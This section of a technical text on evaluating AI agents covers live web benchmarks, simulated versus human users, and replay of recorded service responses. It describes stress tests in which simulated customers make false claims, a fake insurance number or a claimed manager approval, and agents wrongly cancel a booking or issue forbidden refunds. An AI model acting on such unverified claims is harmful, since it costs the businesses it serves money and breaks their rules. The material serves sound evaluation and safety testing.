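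### Dropped tasks and repeated runs

When tasks expire and sites block agents, someone has to decide which results count. Akkil and colleagues examined how developers had used WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. The last column below is calculated from their figures and treats every dropped task as a failure:

| Agent | Tasks dropped | Reported success | Success if dropped tasks count as failures |
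|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | 81.4% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Project Mariner | unknown | 83.5% | unknown |
| Operator | unknown | 87% | unknown |

Browser Use has the highest reported score of the first three agents but the lowest in the last column. Some of the dropped tasks were impossible, but Akkil and colleagues judged that many were only difficult, so its true score on the full benchmark lies between the two.

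The developers also differed in other ways. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. Browser Use's developers rechecked the results that their automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown, but not those marked as successful, so the corrections could only raise the score. More than 75 tasks contained dates that have since passed, and each team changed them differently. The choice of date affects difficulty, because an agent has to click through more calendar months to reach a later one.

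Akkil and colleagues wrote a new version of the benchmark with 535 tasks, which specify the site to use and set dates relative to the day of the test. OpenAI's Operator passed 68.6 per cent of these tasks, while OpenAI had reported 87 per cent on the original benchmark. The new version replaces easy tasks with harder ones, and the tests took place at different times, so the gap does not measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated.

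Rules for repeating runs can change a score just as much. Huang and colleagues repeat any run that times out or crashes until it finishes. Suppose that 56 of an agent's 100 runs pass, 24 fail and 20 time out. If the repeated runs pass at the same rate as the 80 that finished, the score is 56/80, or 70 per cent. Counting the time-outs as failures gives 56 per cent. The higher figure is fair if slow websites caused the time-outs. But if the agent kept clicking the same button until time ran out, repeating those runs removes some of its worst behaviour from the results.

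In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) use a narrower rule to test a small web agent from Microsoft. They retry a task up to five times, but only after browser errors such as a dropped connection, never because the agent finished with a wrong answer. They count any task that still does not finish as wrong. The WebRetriever contest does not allow an agent to restart a task for any reason.

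### The case for live testing

Despite these problems, live sites test abilities that controlled sites may not. Yuan and colleagues argue that controlled sites make agents look more robust than they are, because they lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. Many of the failures Han saw came from similar details. The browser drew some drop-down menus outside the page, so they never appeared in the agent's screenshots, and some embedded charts did not respond to its clicks.

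Rankings from saved pages can also reverse on live sites. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recorded pages. On saved pages from 40 tasks, MindAct chose the right next step 44.3 per cent of the time, ahead of GPT-4 at 28.4 per cent and GPT-3.5 at 15.5 per cent. On the live sites, MindAct completed 25.5 per cent of the required stages, compared with 41.1 per cent for GPT-4 and 35.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. Changes to the sites may have contributed to the reversal, but so may the scoring of the saved-page test, which counts any departure from the recorded path as an error even if the new path works.

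Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, provide a more recent comparison. Their benchmark has 532 long, tedious tasks on four simulated websites, such as adding up the comments on 40 forum posts. They also wrote 70 similar tasks for real websites:

| Model | Real sites | Simulated sites | Real minus simulated, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.4% | 48.3% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 36.8% | −12.5 |
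| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 3.4% | +2.3 |

The models finished in the same order in both tests, which is some evidence that the simulated sites rank agents correctly. The evidence is weak for the top two because GPT-5 passed only five more of the 70 real-site tasks than Gemini did.

GPT-5's 17-point drop from simulated to real sites is too large to be chance alone. With 70 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for its real-site score runs from about 22 to 43 per cent. But the two sets contain different tasks, and the real-site tasks may be harder. The agents also received written tips about each simulated site, which would explain part of the gap if they had no such help on the real ones. Miyai and colleagues report that many real sites blocked the agents and that changing content made answers hard to verify. GPT-4o, however, scored slightly higher on the real sites. To measure the effect of the environment,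 an evaluator would need to run the same tasks on a real site and on a faithful copy of it.

### Actions that live tests leave out

Live benchmarks mostly avoid the actions that do the most damage when they go wrong. Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-7B to stop at what they call critical points, such as entering personal details, sending an email or paying for a flight. They warn that the model may behave unexpectedly beyond these points because its training data stops there. Akkil and colleagues changed an instruction from booking a hotel to finding one, and *DynamicMCPBench* never runs the calls that write to a server.

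An agent that scores well on such tests can find the right flight or hotel, but it might still buy the wrong ticket or make a purchase that its instructions forbid. The shop likewise has to measure forbidden refunds on a copy of its site, because every failure on the live site would refund real money.

### A procedure for comparing agents on live sites

An evaluator who can't reset a site can still compare two agents on it over a stated period. For agents A and B and the 300 shopping tasks, the procedure could be:

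1. Write the rules before the first run. They should name the site for each task, the location and browser, the limits on time and steps, and the errors that allow a retry. Dates in the tasks should be relative to the day of the test. If a task seems impossible, a person who doesn't know which agent failed it should try it on the same day. If that person can't complete it either, the evaluator drops it for both agents.

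2. Run the agents in pairs. For each task, A and B start within a few minutes of each other, in random order, from the same location and with fresh browsers. The order has to be random because the first agent's requests may use up a site's limit and get the second one blocked.

3. Spread the pairs over several days. If the evaluator in the earlier example had run half of the pairs in early March and half in April, the two identical agents would each have passed about 165 tasks. Each round should also include a second run of A, to show how large a gap can arise when the agent is the same. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports seven runs of one unchanged financial research agent, which met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria. An evaluator with one run of each version could easily have mistaken that 12-point spread for an improvement.

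4. Save the evidence and grade at once. Han recommends storing a screenshot with a timestamp alongside each reference answer. The evaluator should also save the pages that the agent saw, so that anyone who disputes a grade later can check it against those pages and not against the current site.

5. Compare the results task by task. Suppose that only B passes on b tasks, only A passes on c tasks, and there are n pairs. Then

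   difference = (b − c)/n

   standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

If b is 45 and c is 25, B is 6.7 points better, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 12 points. A task that a site change makes impossible for both agents counts toward neither b nor c. But tasks on the same site often fail together. If there are several tasks per site, the evaluator should calculate the margin of error from differences between sites, as with continuations that share a prefix.

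6. Report what happened to every run. Each score needs the dates of the test and the number of runs that passed, failed, timed out or met a block, along with every retry and dropped task. Han's first contest entry scored 31 and finished only 79 of the 100 tasks before time ran out. The second scored 41, and Han estimates that about seven of the ten extra points came from finishing more tasks. Without the number of unfinished tasks, a reader would have taken the whole gain for better answers.

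If B performs better, the result applies to these sites during the test period. A redesign can affect the two agents differently, so the evaluator should repeat the paired test after a month or after any major change to the sites, and publish the new result, with its dates, next to the old one.

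## Evaluating agents with human users and simulated users

The customer is also part of the refund agent's environment, but an evaluator can't reset a person to an earlier state. After one conversation, the customer remembers what the agent said and may have learned which arguments work on it. They may also be tired or have decided to keep the item. A second run with the same customer therefore begins from a different state.

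People also vary without any agent's influence. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that built simulated versions of 1,000 people from long interviews. The real people answered the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and their answers only partly matched. The researchers therefore judged the simulations relative to each person's own consistency, and found that they predicted people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as those people's own earlier answers did.

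### What random assignment recovers

An evaluator can observe only one way that a conversation with a human user continues from a given moment. If the agent refuses a refund, the evaluator sees how the customer responds to the refusal, but not how the same customer would have responded to an offer of store credit. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Let Y(A) be 1 if a customer's conversation with agent A succeeds and 0 if it fails, and define Y(B) the same way for the same customer with agent B. The evaluator can observe Y(A) or Y(B), but not both.

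Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average of Y(B) − Y(A). If chance decides which agent each customer meets, the two groups differ only by luck, so the difference between their success rates is an unbiased estimate of that average. Suppose 120 of 200 customers succeed with A and 140 of another 200 succeed with B. The estimated average advantage of B is then 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 points.

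When each customer uses only one of two agents, a trial can't show which customers each agent helps, even with a million customers. Suppose agent A succeeds with 60 per cent of customers and agent B with 70 per cent. B might help 10 per cent of customers and harm nobody, or 40 per cent might succeed only with B and 30 per cent only with A. If the evaluator could copy a customer, they could run both agents from the same moment and compare the results for that customer.

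An evaluator can also randomise partway through a conversation. Whenever the agent is about to refuse a refund, a program could choose at random between a plain refusal and a refusal with store credit. This gives the average effect of offering credit to customers who reach that point, but cannot show whether the plain refusal made a particular customer complain. It also assumes that customers do not influence one another, which would be false if they posted successful arguments online.

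Recruiting a new person for every conversation is expensive, so researchers often use each person several times. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people held 2,124 conversations with AI assistants, an average of 14.5 each over two to three hours. By the tenth conversation, a participant may be better at phrasing requests or may be hurrying to finish. *Lost in Simulation* gave each participant four of 18 tasks in random order, so that practice and fatigue did not always affect the same tasks. Its statistical model also accounted for similarity among results from the same person.

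If each person tries both agents, evaluators should randomize which one comes first, so that a practice effect of the same size in both orders cancels out. But if agent B explains the refund rules clearly and agent A does not, people who use B first will do better with A than they otherwise would, and the gap between the agents will look too small. Comparing only the first conversations avoids this carry-over but discards half the data.

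### A customer that the evaluator can copy

When a language model plays the customer, the customer becomes a program that the evaluator can save and fork with the rest of the environment. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* describes DIVERT, a tool that researchers at IBM released in April 2026 to search for failures in this way. It works as follows:

1. Run complete conversations between the agent and the simulated customer. Before each customer message, save the conversation, the internal state of both programs, the database and the random seed.
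2. Give a finished conversation to a language model, which picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most.
3. Generate three alternative messages that pursue the same goal, and keep the one least similar in meaning to the original.
4. Restore the snapshot, insert the new message and let the conversation continue. The tool can later branch the new conversation too.

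In one example, a customer wants to cancel a flight but has no proof of insurance. In the original conversation, the agent correctly declines and escalates the case. In a branch of that conversation, the customer supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the booking even though the airline's record shows no insurance.

The researchers compared several ways of spending 12 conversations per task. The agent and the simulated customer both used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and the figures are averages over airline, retail and telecom tasks:

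| How the 12 conversations began | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| All from the start | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 from the start, 4 from a chosen message, with ordinary replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with directed replies | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, keeping the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

The full DIVERT method found 19 per cent more failures per token. Resuming at a chosen message, without any special replies, produced more than half of this gain, but on its own it found failures in fewer tasks than complete conversations did. On the airline tasks, DIVERT conversations used 19.6 per cent fewer agent tokens than complete ones.

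#### Why the failures do not give a rate

A failure after a directed reply proves that the agent can fail, provided a customer could have written that reply. The share of branches that fail is weak evidence of how often customers will encounter the failure, because DIVERT chooses both the moment and the message for their effect on the agent.

Suppose that in one branch of the refund conversation, the customer claims that a manager has already approved the refund, and the agent issues a forbidden refund in 12 of 40 continuations. The agent then fails about 30 per cent of the time after that message in that conversation. Such failures add about 0.06 percentage points to the shop's overall failure rate if one customer in 500 makes such a claim, and 1.5 points if one in 20 does. The simulator can't be used to determine how often real customers make the claim, but records of real conversations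 might help.

The evaluator also has to read the simulated customer's message before counting the failure, because an agent is unlikely to complete a task that the customer has stopped pursuing. In more than 700 airline cases, a language model judged that 25.27 per cent of DIVERT's replacement messages did not pursue the customer's stated goal, compared with 28.12 per cent of the simulator's original messages. The directed replies therefore did not make the problem worse. The same model had written the messages it judged, so it may have missed some that strayed from the goal.

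### Comparisons with real people

*Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could mistake the 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

The researchers then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, and gave them to people in four countries. Success averaged 50.0 per cent with the simulator and 45.2 per cent with participants in the United States. The averages are close partly because larger differences at individual difficulty levels offset each other. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of the US participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs,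 but with only 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five.

Some of the first gap is probably an artefact of sorting tasks by so few runs. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Each level also contained only three tasks.

To summarise the gaps, the researchers calculated a calibration error, which is the average absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and real users across the difficulty levels. The error varied between groups. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

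| Participants | Calibration error, in points | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was significant across all ages after adjusting for education and experience with AI. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1 against 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so it cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Testing only with the simulator would have shown no difference between the groups.

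The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9 per cent of the simulated conversations but only 24.5 per cent of the human ones. Human users were more often at fault than simulated users, for example because they misunderstood the task or completed only part of it. An agent that serves real customers has to catch such mistakes, and tests with simulated users may contain too few of them.

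#### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

A second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), covered all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Three groups, totalling 451 people, each worked through the full set with an agent based on GPT-5.2, and 31 simulators did the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models simulating the user, reaching up to 77.8 per cent.

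Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1.0 per cent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's messages. In a task about returning an air purifier, one person gave just a name and a postcode when asked for identification and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tasks such as planning trips and recipes, where people mostly worked step by step and simulators more often asked for the whole plan at once.

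Zhou and colleagues combine six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, one concerns success rates, and one concerns users' ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

On success rates alone, the best simulators came much closer to matching people. The calibration error was 0.081 between groups of people and 0.096 for GPT-4o, so most of GPT-4o's error may be ordinary variation between samples. GPT-5.1's error was 0.172, so a newer general model does not necessarily simulate users better. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an error of 0.069 on τ-bench for a small model trained specifically to play users, against 0.188 for GPT-5.5.

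#### When realism makes the results worse

Asking a simulator to act more like a person may not help. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *Lost in Simulation* found that limiting politeness improved calibration for some groups, including Indian participants, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English.

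*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several ways of giving a simulator a persona, using 483 of the human conversations from the 165-task study. One method, PPol, made Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's messages look much more human to a judging model. But the agent's success rate with that simulator differed by 34 points from its 61 per cent with human users, compared with 21 points when Gemini had no persona. The paper's own method, CUE, reduced the gap to 12 points with Gemini, but did worse than no persona with the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

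CUE can also build a persona from one person's finished conversation and run the task again, which comes close to forking that person. But Kantharuban and Mueller point out that a persona's agreement with a past conversation does not show what the person would do in a future one. It also does not show what the person would have written if the agent had answered differently, since nobody observed that.

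### Uses and limits of simulated users

Unlike any group of people, a simulator can start every conversation from the same instructions, never get tired, and let the evaluator fork the conversation before any message. When an agent breaks a rule after a plausible message, the failure is real whether a person or a simulator wrote that message. Simulators can also be useful for comparing systems even if they don't write like people. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a language model's relevance judgements ranked search systems much as official assessors did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91, even though the messages it wrote as a user averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. But those rankings came from judging documents, which is easier to get right than a whole conversation.

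There is no evidence on whether conversational agents would rank in the same order with simulated users as with human users, because both studies of τ-bench with human users tested a single agent. The order could plausibly differ. Suppose agent A asks ten questions before acting and agent B asks three. A simulator answers all ten, while some real customers give up, so simulation inflates A's score more than B's.

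Errors of this kind can distort results even when they are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which model-generated labels were 90 per cent accurate. When researchers used these labels in place of human ones to estimate a relationship, the estimate was off by about 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. A simulator's errors distort a comparison between agents when they affect the agents differently, but a simulator that is equally lenient to both would leave the difference between them intact.

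### Searching with simulators and calibrating with people

For the refund agent, an evaluator can combine the two kinds of user as follows:

1. Search widely with simulators. Use several models as the customer, run complete conversations on every task, and then branch from them with directed replies. Keep the two sets apart, because only the complete conversations can enter a simulated success rate.

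2. Check the failures. A person reads the message that preceded each one and decides whether a customer could have sent it. The evaluator then starts repeated continuations from the same snapshot to see how reliably the agent fails there.

3. Recruit people who resemble the shop's customers, including the groups for whom simulators do worst. Draw a random sample of tasks, with both easy and hard ones, and assign each person to an agent at random. The conversations should use a test copy of the shop. Participants need to know what they want, but not how to ask for it. They are still playing a role, and someone who stands to lose their own money may argue harder.

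4. Grade the conversations in two ways. Zhou and colleagues found that people considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's grader had failed to be successful. Neither verdict is enough for the shop, since a customer who receives a forbidden refund will probably be delighted.

5. Use the human results to correct the simulated ones, separately for each agent. Let H be the success rate with people on the sampled tasks, S₁ the simulated rate on the same tasks, and S₂ the simulated rate on all tasks. Then

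   estimate = H + λ(S₂ − S₁)

   where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the simulated rate is 70 per cent on 1,000 tasks. On a random 200 of them, it is 71 per cent, and the rate with people is 58 per cent. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 57.5 per cent. The human sample sets the level, and the simulated runs correct for its being slightly easier than the full set.

6. Decide whether the correction is worth making. If r is the correlation between human and simulated results on the same tasks, n people and N simulated tasks give about as much precision, with the best choice of λ, as

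   n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N)) people

With 200 people and 1,000 tasks, a correlation of 0.7 between simulated and human outcomes improves precision as much as adding 129 people would, but a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to adding only seven. Kantharuban and Mueller's best simulator scored 0.62 at matching the outcomes of individual human conversations, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. For now, the gain in precision is likely to be small, and the main benefit of the human sample is to remove the simulator's bias.

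7. Test the correction on new people. If the evaluator adjusted the simulator's prompt to match one set of conversations, its agreement with that set says little. The human sample also needs repeating after a major change to the agent, because a simulator that was 13 points too generous to the old version may be wrong by a different amount about the new one.

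## Serving recorded responses to an agent

An evaluator who can't reset an external service, such as a live website or a delivery company's package tracker, can record its responses and replay them in later runs. The evaluator then has to decide when a new request matches a recorded one, and what to do when a request has no match.

### Making the recording

Agents reach most models, tools and websites over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. The usual recorder is a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and these services:

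1. The evaluator sends the agent's traffic through the proxy. Most services encrypt their traffic, so the agent's computer must first accept a security certificate from the proxy, which lets the proxy read the messages.
2. The proxy forwards each request to the real service and saves it together with the response.
3. It removes passwords and access keys before writing the file. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a recorder that does this automatically, so that developers can store recordings alongside their code.
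4. In a later run, the proxy looks for each new request among the saved ones and returns the saved response without contacting the service.

If an evaluator replays both the model's and the tools' recorded responses, repeating the original run costs almost nothing, but the model makes no new decisions, so the test covers only the program around the model. To learn how the agent behaves, the evaluator has to run the model live and replay only the tools' responses. The model can then make a tool call that isn't in the recording.

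A web archive in the WARC format records whole pages by storing the text, scripts, images and headers that a site sent. The browser runs the scripts again on replay, so a menu or date picker still responds to clicks if it needs nothing more from the server. However, the scripts may not behave exactly as they did originally. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) reports that scripts' calls to browser functions differed from the baseline by 13 per cent on average in common HTTP archives, but by only 0.7 per cent when the researchers recorded the activity inside the browser. These in-browser recordings describe what a page did but can't respond to a new click, so they are better suited to studying web pages than to testing agents.

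### Deciding when two requests match

The strictest common rule requires the whole request to be identical. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that computes a hash of everything sent to the model, including the instructions, the messages and the list of tools, and returns a recorded response only if the hash is the same. But many requests contain details that change every time. A recorder can ignore or standardise these details, at some risk:

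| What varies | Usual remedy | How the remedy can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Headers, such as the browser version | Ignore them | One header may identify the customer whose orders the service returns |
| Session tokens and random identifiers | Replace them with standard values | Two customers' sessions become indistinguishable |
| Timestamps | Remove them | The date may be part of the question, as in a search for deliveries on 5 March |
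| Order of requests | Match on content, not position | A repeated request receives an answer from before the agent changed something |

The model's provider can introduce random identifiers. Docker notes that OpenAI's service gives each tool call a new random ID, which would make every later request in the conversation differ from the recorded one. Docker's recorder therefore standardises these IDs before comparing requests.

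The parts of a request that change differ from one website to another. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a system from Apple for training web agents, finds these parts automatically. It records an agent's browsing session, plays it back and collects the requests that no longer match the recording. It then compares each of these with the most similar recorded request to see which parts changed, writes rules for that site, and checks the rules with the network switched off.

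A recorder that returns responses in their original order can also give the wrong response when an agent reorders its requests. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fetched a customer's submission before the policy until a change to its prompt reversed the order. The recorder would then answer the request for the policy with the submission. The paper describes a method that instead matches on the request's contents and the simulated state of the session.

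Matching requests by their contents alone is not enough either, because the same request can have different correct answers at different times. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file, edits it and reads it again. The two read requests are identical, but returning the first response again would hide the edit. The same problem would arise if the refund agent looked up an order before and after paying a refund.

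Vijaya Kumar and colleagues therefore reuse a response only if the agent's whole sequence of tool calls so far matches a recorded one. If the tools are deterministic, this guarantees that the environment is in the same state. It also makes matches rarer, because changing the order of two lookups creates a new sequence unless the developer has marked those tools as read-only. In training, where the same task is run many times, up to 70 per cent of calls still had a match.

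A matching rule that is too strict produces misses, which the evaluator can count, but one that is too loose returns the wrong response without any error. The evaluator can check for these false matches by changing one important detail in recorded requests, such as the order number, and confirming that each altered request misses.

### WARC-Bench and agrepl

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 438 short web tasks on archived pages. The 200 test tasks all use archives of real websites, such as GitHub and Google Earth. The other 238 are for development, and 178 of them use artificial sites. A typical task is to choose a date or set a slider, which takes a person between one and 20 actions. A program checks the result, for example whether the slider is at 4.

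The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, passed 64.8 per cent of the test tasks, and one using GPT-5 passed 51.3 per cent. Both models are from 2025, so the scores are out of date. On the 60 development tasks that use real sites, three people averaged 87.1 per cent and the agent using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.7 per cent.

Short tasks suit an archive because the agent has few chances to leave the recorded pages. If it clicks a link to a page that is not in the archive, the server returns an error. An agent that never recovers fails the task, even if the link would have worked on the real site. Sites that block robots often can't be archived, so the benchmark leaves them out, as live benchmarks often do.

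Some evidence suggests that the archived tasks rank agents sensibly. Srivastava and colleagues also ran six models on WebArena, whose longer tasks use working websites that the evaluator hosts. Both sets of tasks ranked the models in the same order, except for two models that were one point apart on the archived tasks. WebArena's sites are imitations, though, so this doesn't show that the order would hold on the live web.

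*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, a proxy that records an agent's exchanges with models and other services and replays them without outside network access. When comparing two runs, it separates meaningful header differences from noise. In 250 replays of five workloads, agrepl achieved a perfect replay fidelity score of 1.0 and cut the median time per step by 98.3 per cent.

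This result shows that agrepl can reproduce what it has stored. According to the project's public repository, replay looks up recorded responses, including the model's. The test therefore does not show how often an agent with a live model or a new prompt would make a request that has no recorded response. The 250 replays also cover only five workloads. If each workload counts as one trial, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent across workloads.

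Agents with live models miss the recording much more often. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded calls to about 1,000 online tools and then tested 16 versions of a small model against the recording. Only 33.1 per cent of the agents' 124,765 calls exactly matched a recorded one. Even if each request had an independent 99.2 per cent chance of matching, only about 85 per cent of runs with 20 requests would finish without a miss.

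### What to do when a request is missing

Suppose the refund agent looks up a second order that nobody looked up in the original run. The evaluator has four options:

| Response to the miss | What the agent receives | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Nothing further | Results for runs inside the recording, and limits on the overall rate |
| Return an error | A message that the lookup failed | A rate for a service that rejects every unrecorded request |
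| Let a model invent a response | A plausible order record | Proof that a failure can happen, if the real service could have sent that record; a rate only for the simulated service |
| Call the live service | Today's order record | A rate for a mixture of the recorded state and the current one |

**Stopping the run** when a request matches no recording avoids giving the agent a false response. The coding-agent recorder hetu does this and never contacts the live service instead. It also shows how the new request differs from the recorded one, which helps the evaluator find matching rules that are too strict.

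**Returning an error** lets the run finish but changes the agent's situation. The agent may give up or return to the recorded path. Lu and colleagues return an error when a model judges that a request differs in meaning from every recorded one, which happened to 34.7 per cent of calls. They argue that these were mostly bad requests, because 66.8 per cent of calls in failed runs differed greatly from the recorded path, compared with 13.8 per cent in successful runs. But the same pattern would appear if reasonable requests led to errors that then caused the runs to fail.

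**An invented response** keeps the run going, but it may contain facts that the real service would not have returned. For example, if the real order was a final sale and the invented record omits this, the grader could accept a refund that broke the rules. In *Firefly*, a model wrote 13.8 per cent of the responses, based on the most similar recorded ones. For another 18.4 per cent, it chose a recorded response that it judged equivalent. OpenAI also uses a model to simulate tools when it forecasts behaviour from recorded conversations.

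*GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents that plan group trips, stores invented responses in a separate file. This keeps the main recording limited to real responses and lets researchers send the missing requests to the real services later. *CacheRL* (2026) describes a much looser method for training. If the recording has no exact or similar call, the system returns any recorded result from the same tool. In the shop, the agent could ask about one customer's order and receive another's.

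**Calling the live service** gives a real response, but one based on the service's current state, which may not match the recording. The recording may show a parcel in transit while the live service reports that the customer returned it last week. A live refund call would also pay out real money. The approach is much safer when the evaluator controls the service. When a call has no recorded match, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues restore a sandbox to the last matching point and run the remaining calls there, so the new response fits the agent's history.

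Whichever option the evaluator chooses, the log should mark the first miss in each run. Anyone who distrusts the errors, invented responses or live calls can then treat the run as if it had stopped there.

### Bounding the failure rate

Suppose the evaluator runs the refund agent 1,000 times against a recording and stops each run at its first miss. 850 runs finish without a miss, and 17 of them end in a forbidden refund. The other 150 miss before any such refund, and the evaluator can treat them like the unexplored runs in an incomplete search. The failure rate is 1.7 per cent (17/1,000) if none of these 150 would have failed and 16.7 per cent (167/1,000) if all of them would have. Allowing for sampling error, with 95 per cent confidence limits on both ends, the range widens to about 1 to 19 per cent.

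Dropping the 150 runs with a miss and reporting 17/850, or 2 per cent, assumes that those runs would have failed as often as the others. They may well be riskier, because a miss means that the agent did something unusual. Increasing the number of runs against the same recording to 100,000 would almost eliminate the sampling error but leave the 15-point gap.

Dropping misses can also distort a comparison, because the agent that made a recording misses less often than any other agent would. Suppose the shop's old agent misses in 20 of 1,000 runs and fails in 29 of the remaining 980. If the evaluator ignores misses, the new agent looks better, with a failure rate of 2 per cent against the old agent's 3 per cent. But the missed runs could have passed or failed, so the old agent's rate lies between 2.9 and 4.9 per cent and the new agent's between 1.7 and 16.7 per cent. The evaluator can't tell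 from the recording which agent is safer.

To narrow the range, the evaluator can pick 50 of the 150 runs at random and continue them in a restored copy of the services to see what happens after a miss. If ten of the 50 fail, about 30 of the 150 would have failed, and the estimated overall failure rate is 4.7 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample of 50, the range is about 3.2 to 6.8 per cent, much narrower than before. The evaluator can also record more responses, ideally from several agents, so that the recording doesn't reflect one agent's habits.

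Removing the tasks that cause misses makes the results look cleaner but narrows what they cover. Kar and colleagues kept only the tasks that one agent could complete with the network off, which left about 15,600. This is reasonable for training, but in a test it would favour agents that take the same routes as the agent used to select the tasks.

### Testing a fix with part of the run live

A recording is more reliable when the evaluator wants to test a change to one tool. Suppose the shop adds a check to the refund tool after the forbidden refund. But if the refund tool's responses also come from the recording, the new check never runs, so the test can't show whether it works.

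Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, solve this with what they call cut-point replay. Developers mark each place where the agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses what to do next, and Chronicle records the input and output there. In a later test, it serves the recorded outputs at some of these points and runs the others live with the new code. For the refund, it would serve the model's original decision to pay, then run the new refund tool on the recorded order and amount.

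Chronicle finds responses by tool name and call count, so the third call to a tool receives the third recorded response for that tool. The test stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls than in the recorded run, but it doesn't detect when the agent makes the same calls in a different order.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small, simulated incidents. In each, a model decides, a tool acts and a model responds, with fixed programs standing in for the models. In one incident, the agent uses the order number as the refund amount, and the fix is a limit on refunds. In another, the agent reads an amount of money as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 worth when the customer asked for about $1,000. For each incident, they tested the faulty tool, the fixed one and a version with a harmless edit. Cut-point replay gave the right verdict every time. Replay that served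 every step from the record rejected all three versions, because it always returned the original unsafe result.

They then made 192 mutants of the fixed tools, each a copy with one small change, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". A test catches a mutant if its verdict on the mutant differs from its verdict on the correct fix. Cut-point replay caught 51 mutants, and full replay caught none.

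None of the 141 mutants that cut-point replay failed to catch allowed the recorded unsafe action. Of these, 110 behaved exactly like the correct fix on the recorded input. For instance, if the limit is $500 and the recorded refund was $10,482, the tool blocks the refund whether it rejects amounts above $500 or amounts of $500 and above. The other 31 changed details that the test is designed to ignore, such as a status label, and still blocked the action. The test caught 62 per cent of the 82 mutants that changed the tool's behaviour on the recorded input.

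The 110 cases show the limit of testing with a single incident. To check the boundary in the refund tool, the evaluator has to add inputs just below, at and just above $500. The incidents are also easier than real ones, because Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, fixes and tests together and included no loops or retries. A cut-point test can show that the new check blocks this refund, but not how often the agent will ask for such a refund or whether a live model would offer store credit when refused.

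Old logs alone are enough to evaluate some changes. *agent-risk* (2026) considers approval gates, which stop an agent when a proposed action looks too risky. A stricter gate only ends some runs earlier, so the logged run shows what would have happened up to that point. The log has to include when any harm occurred, because a gate can't prevent a refund that the agent has already issued. A looser gate lets runs continue past the point where the old gate stopped them, and the log doesn't show what would have happened next. *agent-risk* therefore recommends logging with the most permissive gate that is safe and using those logs to assess stricter ones.

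### Why logs mislead when the model changes

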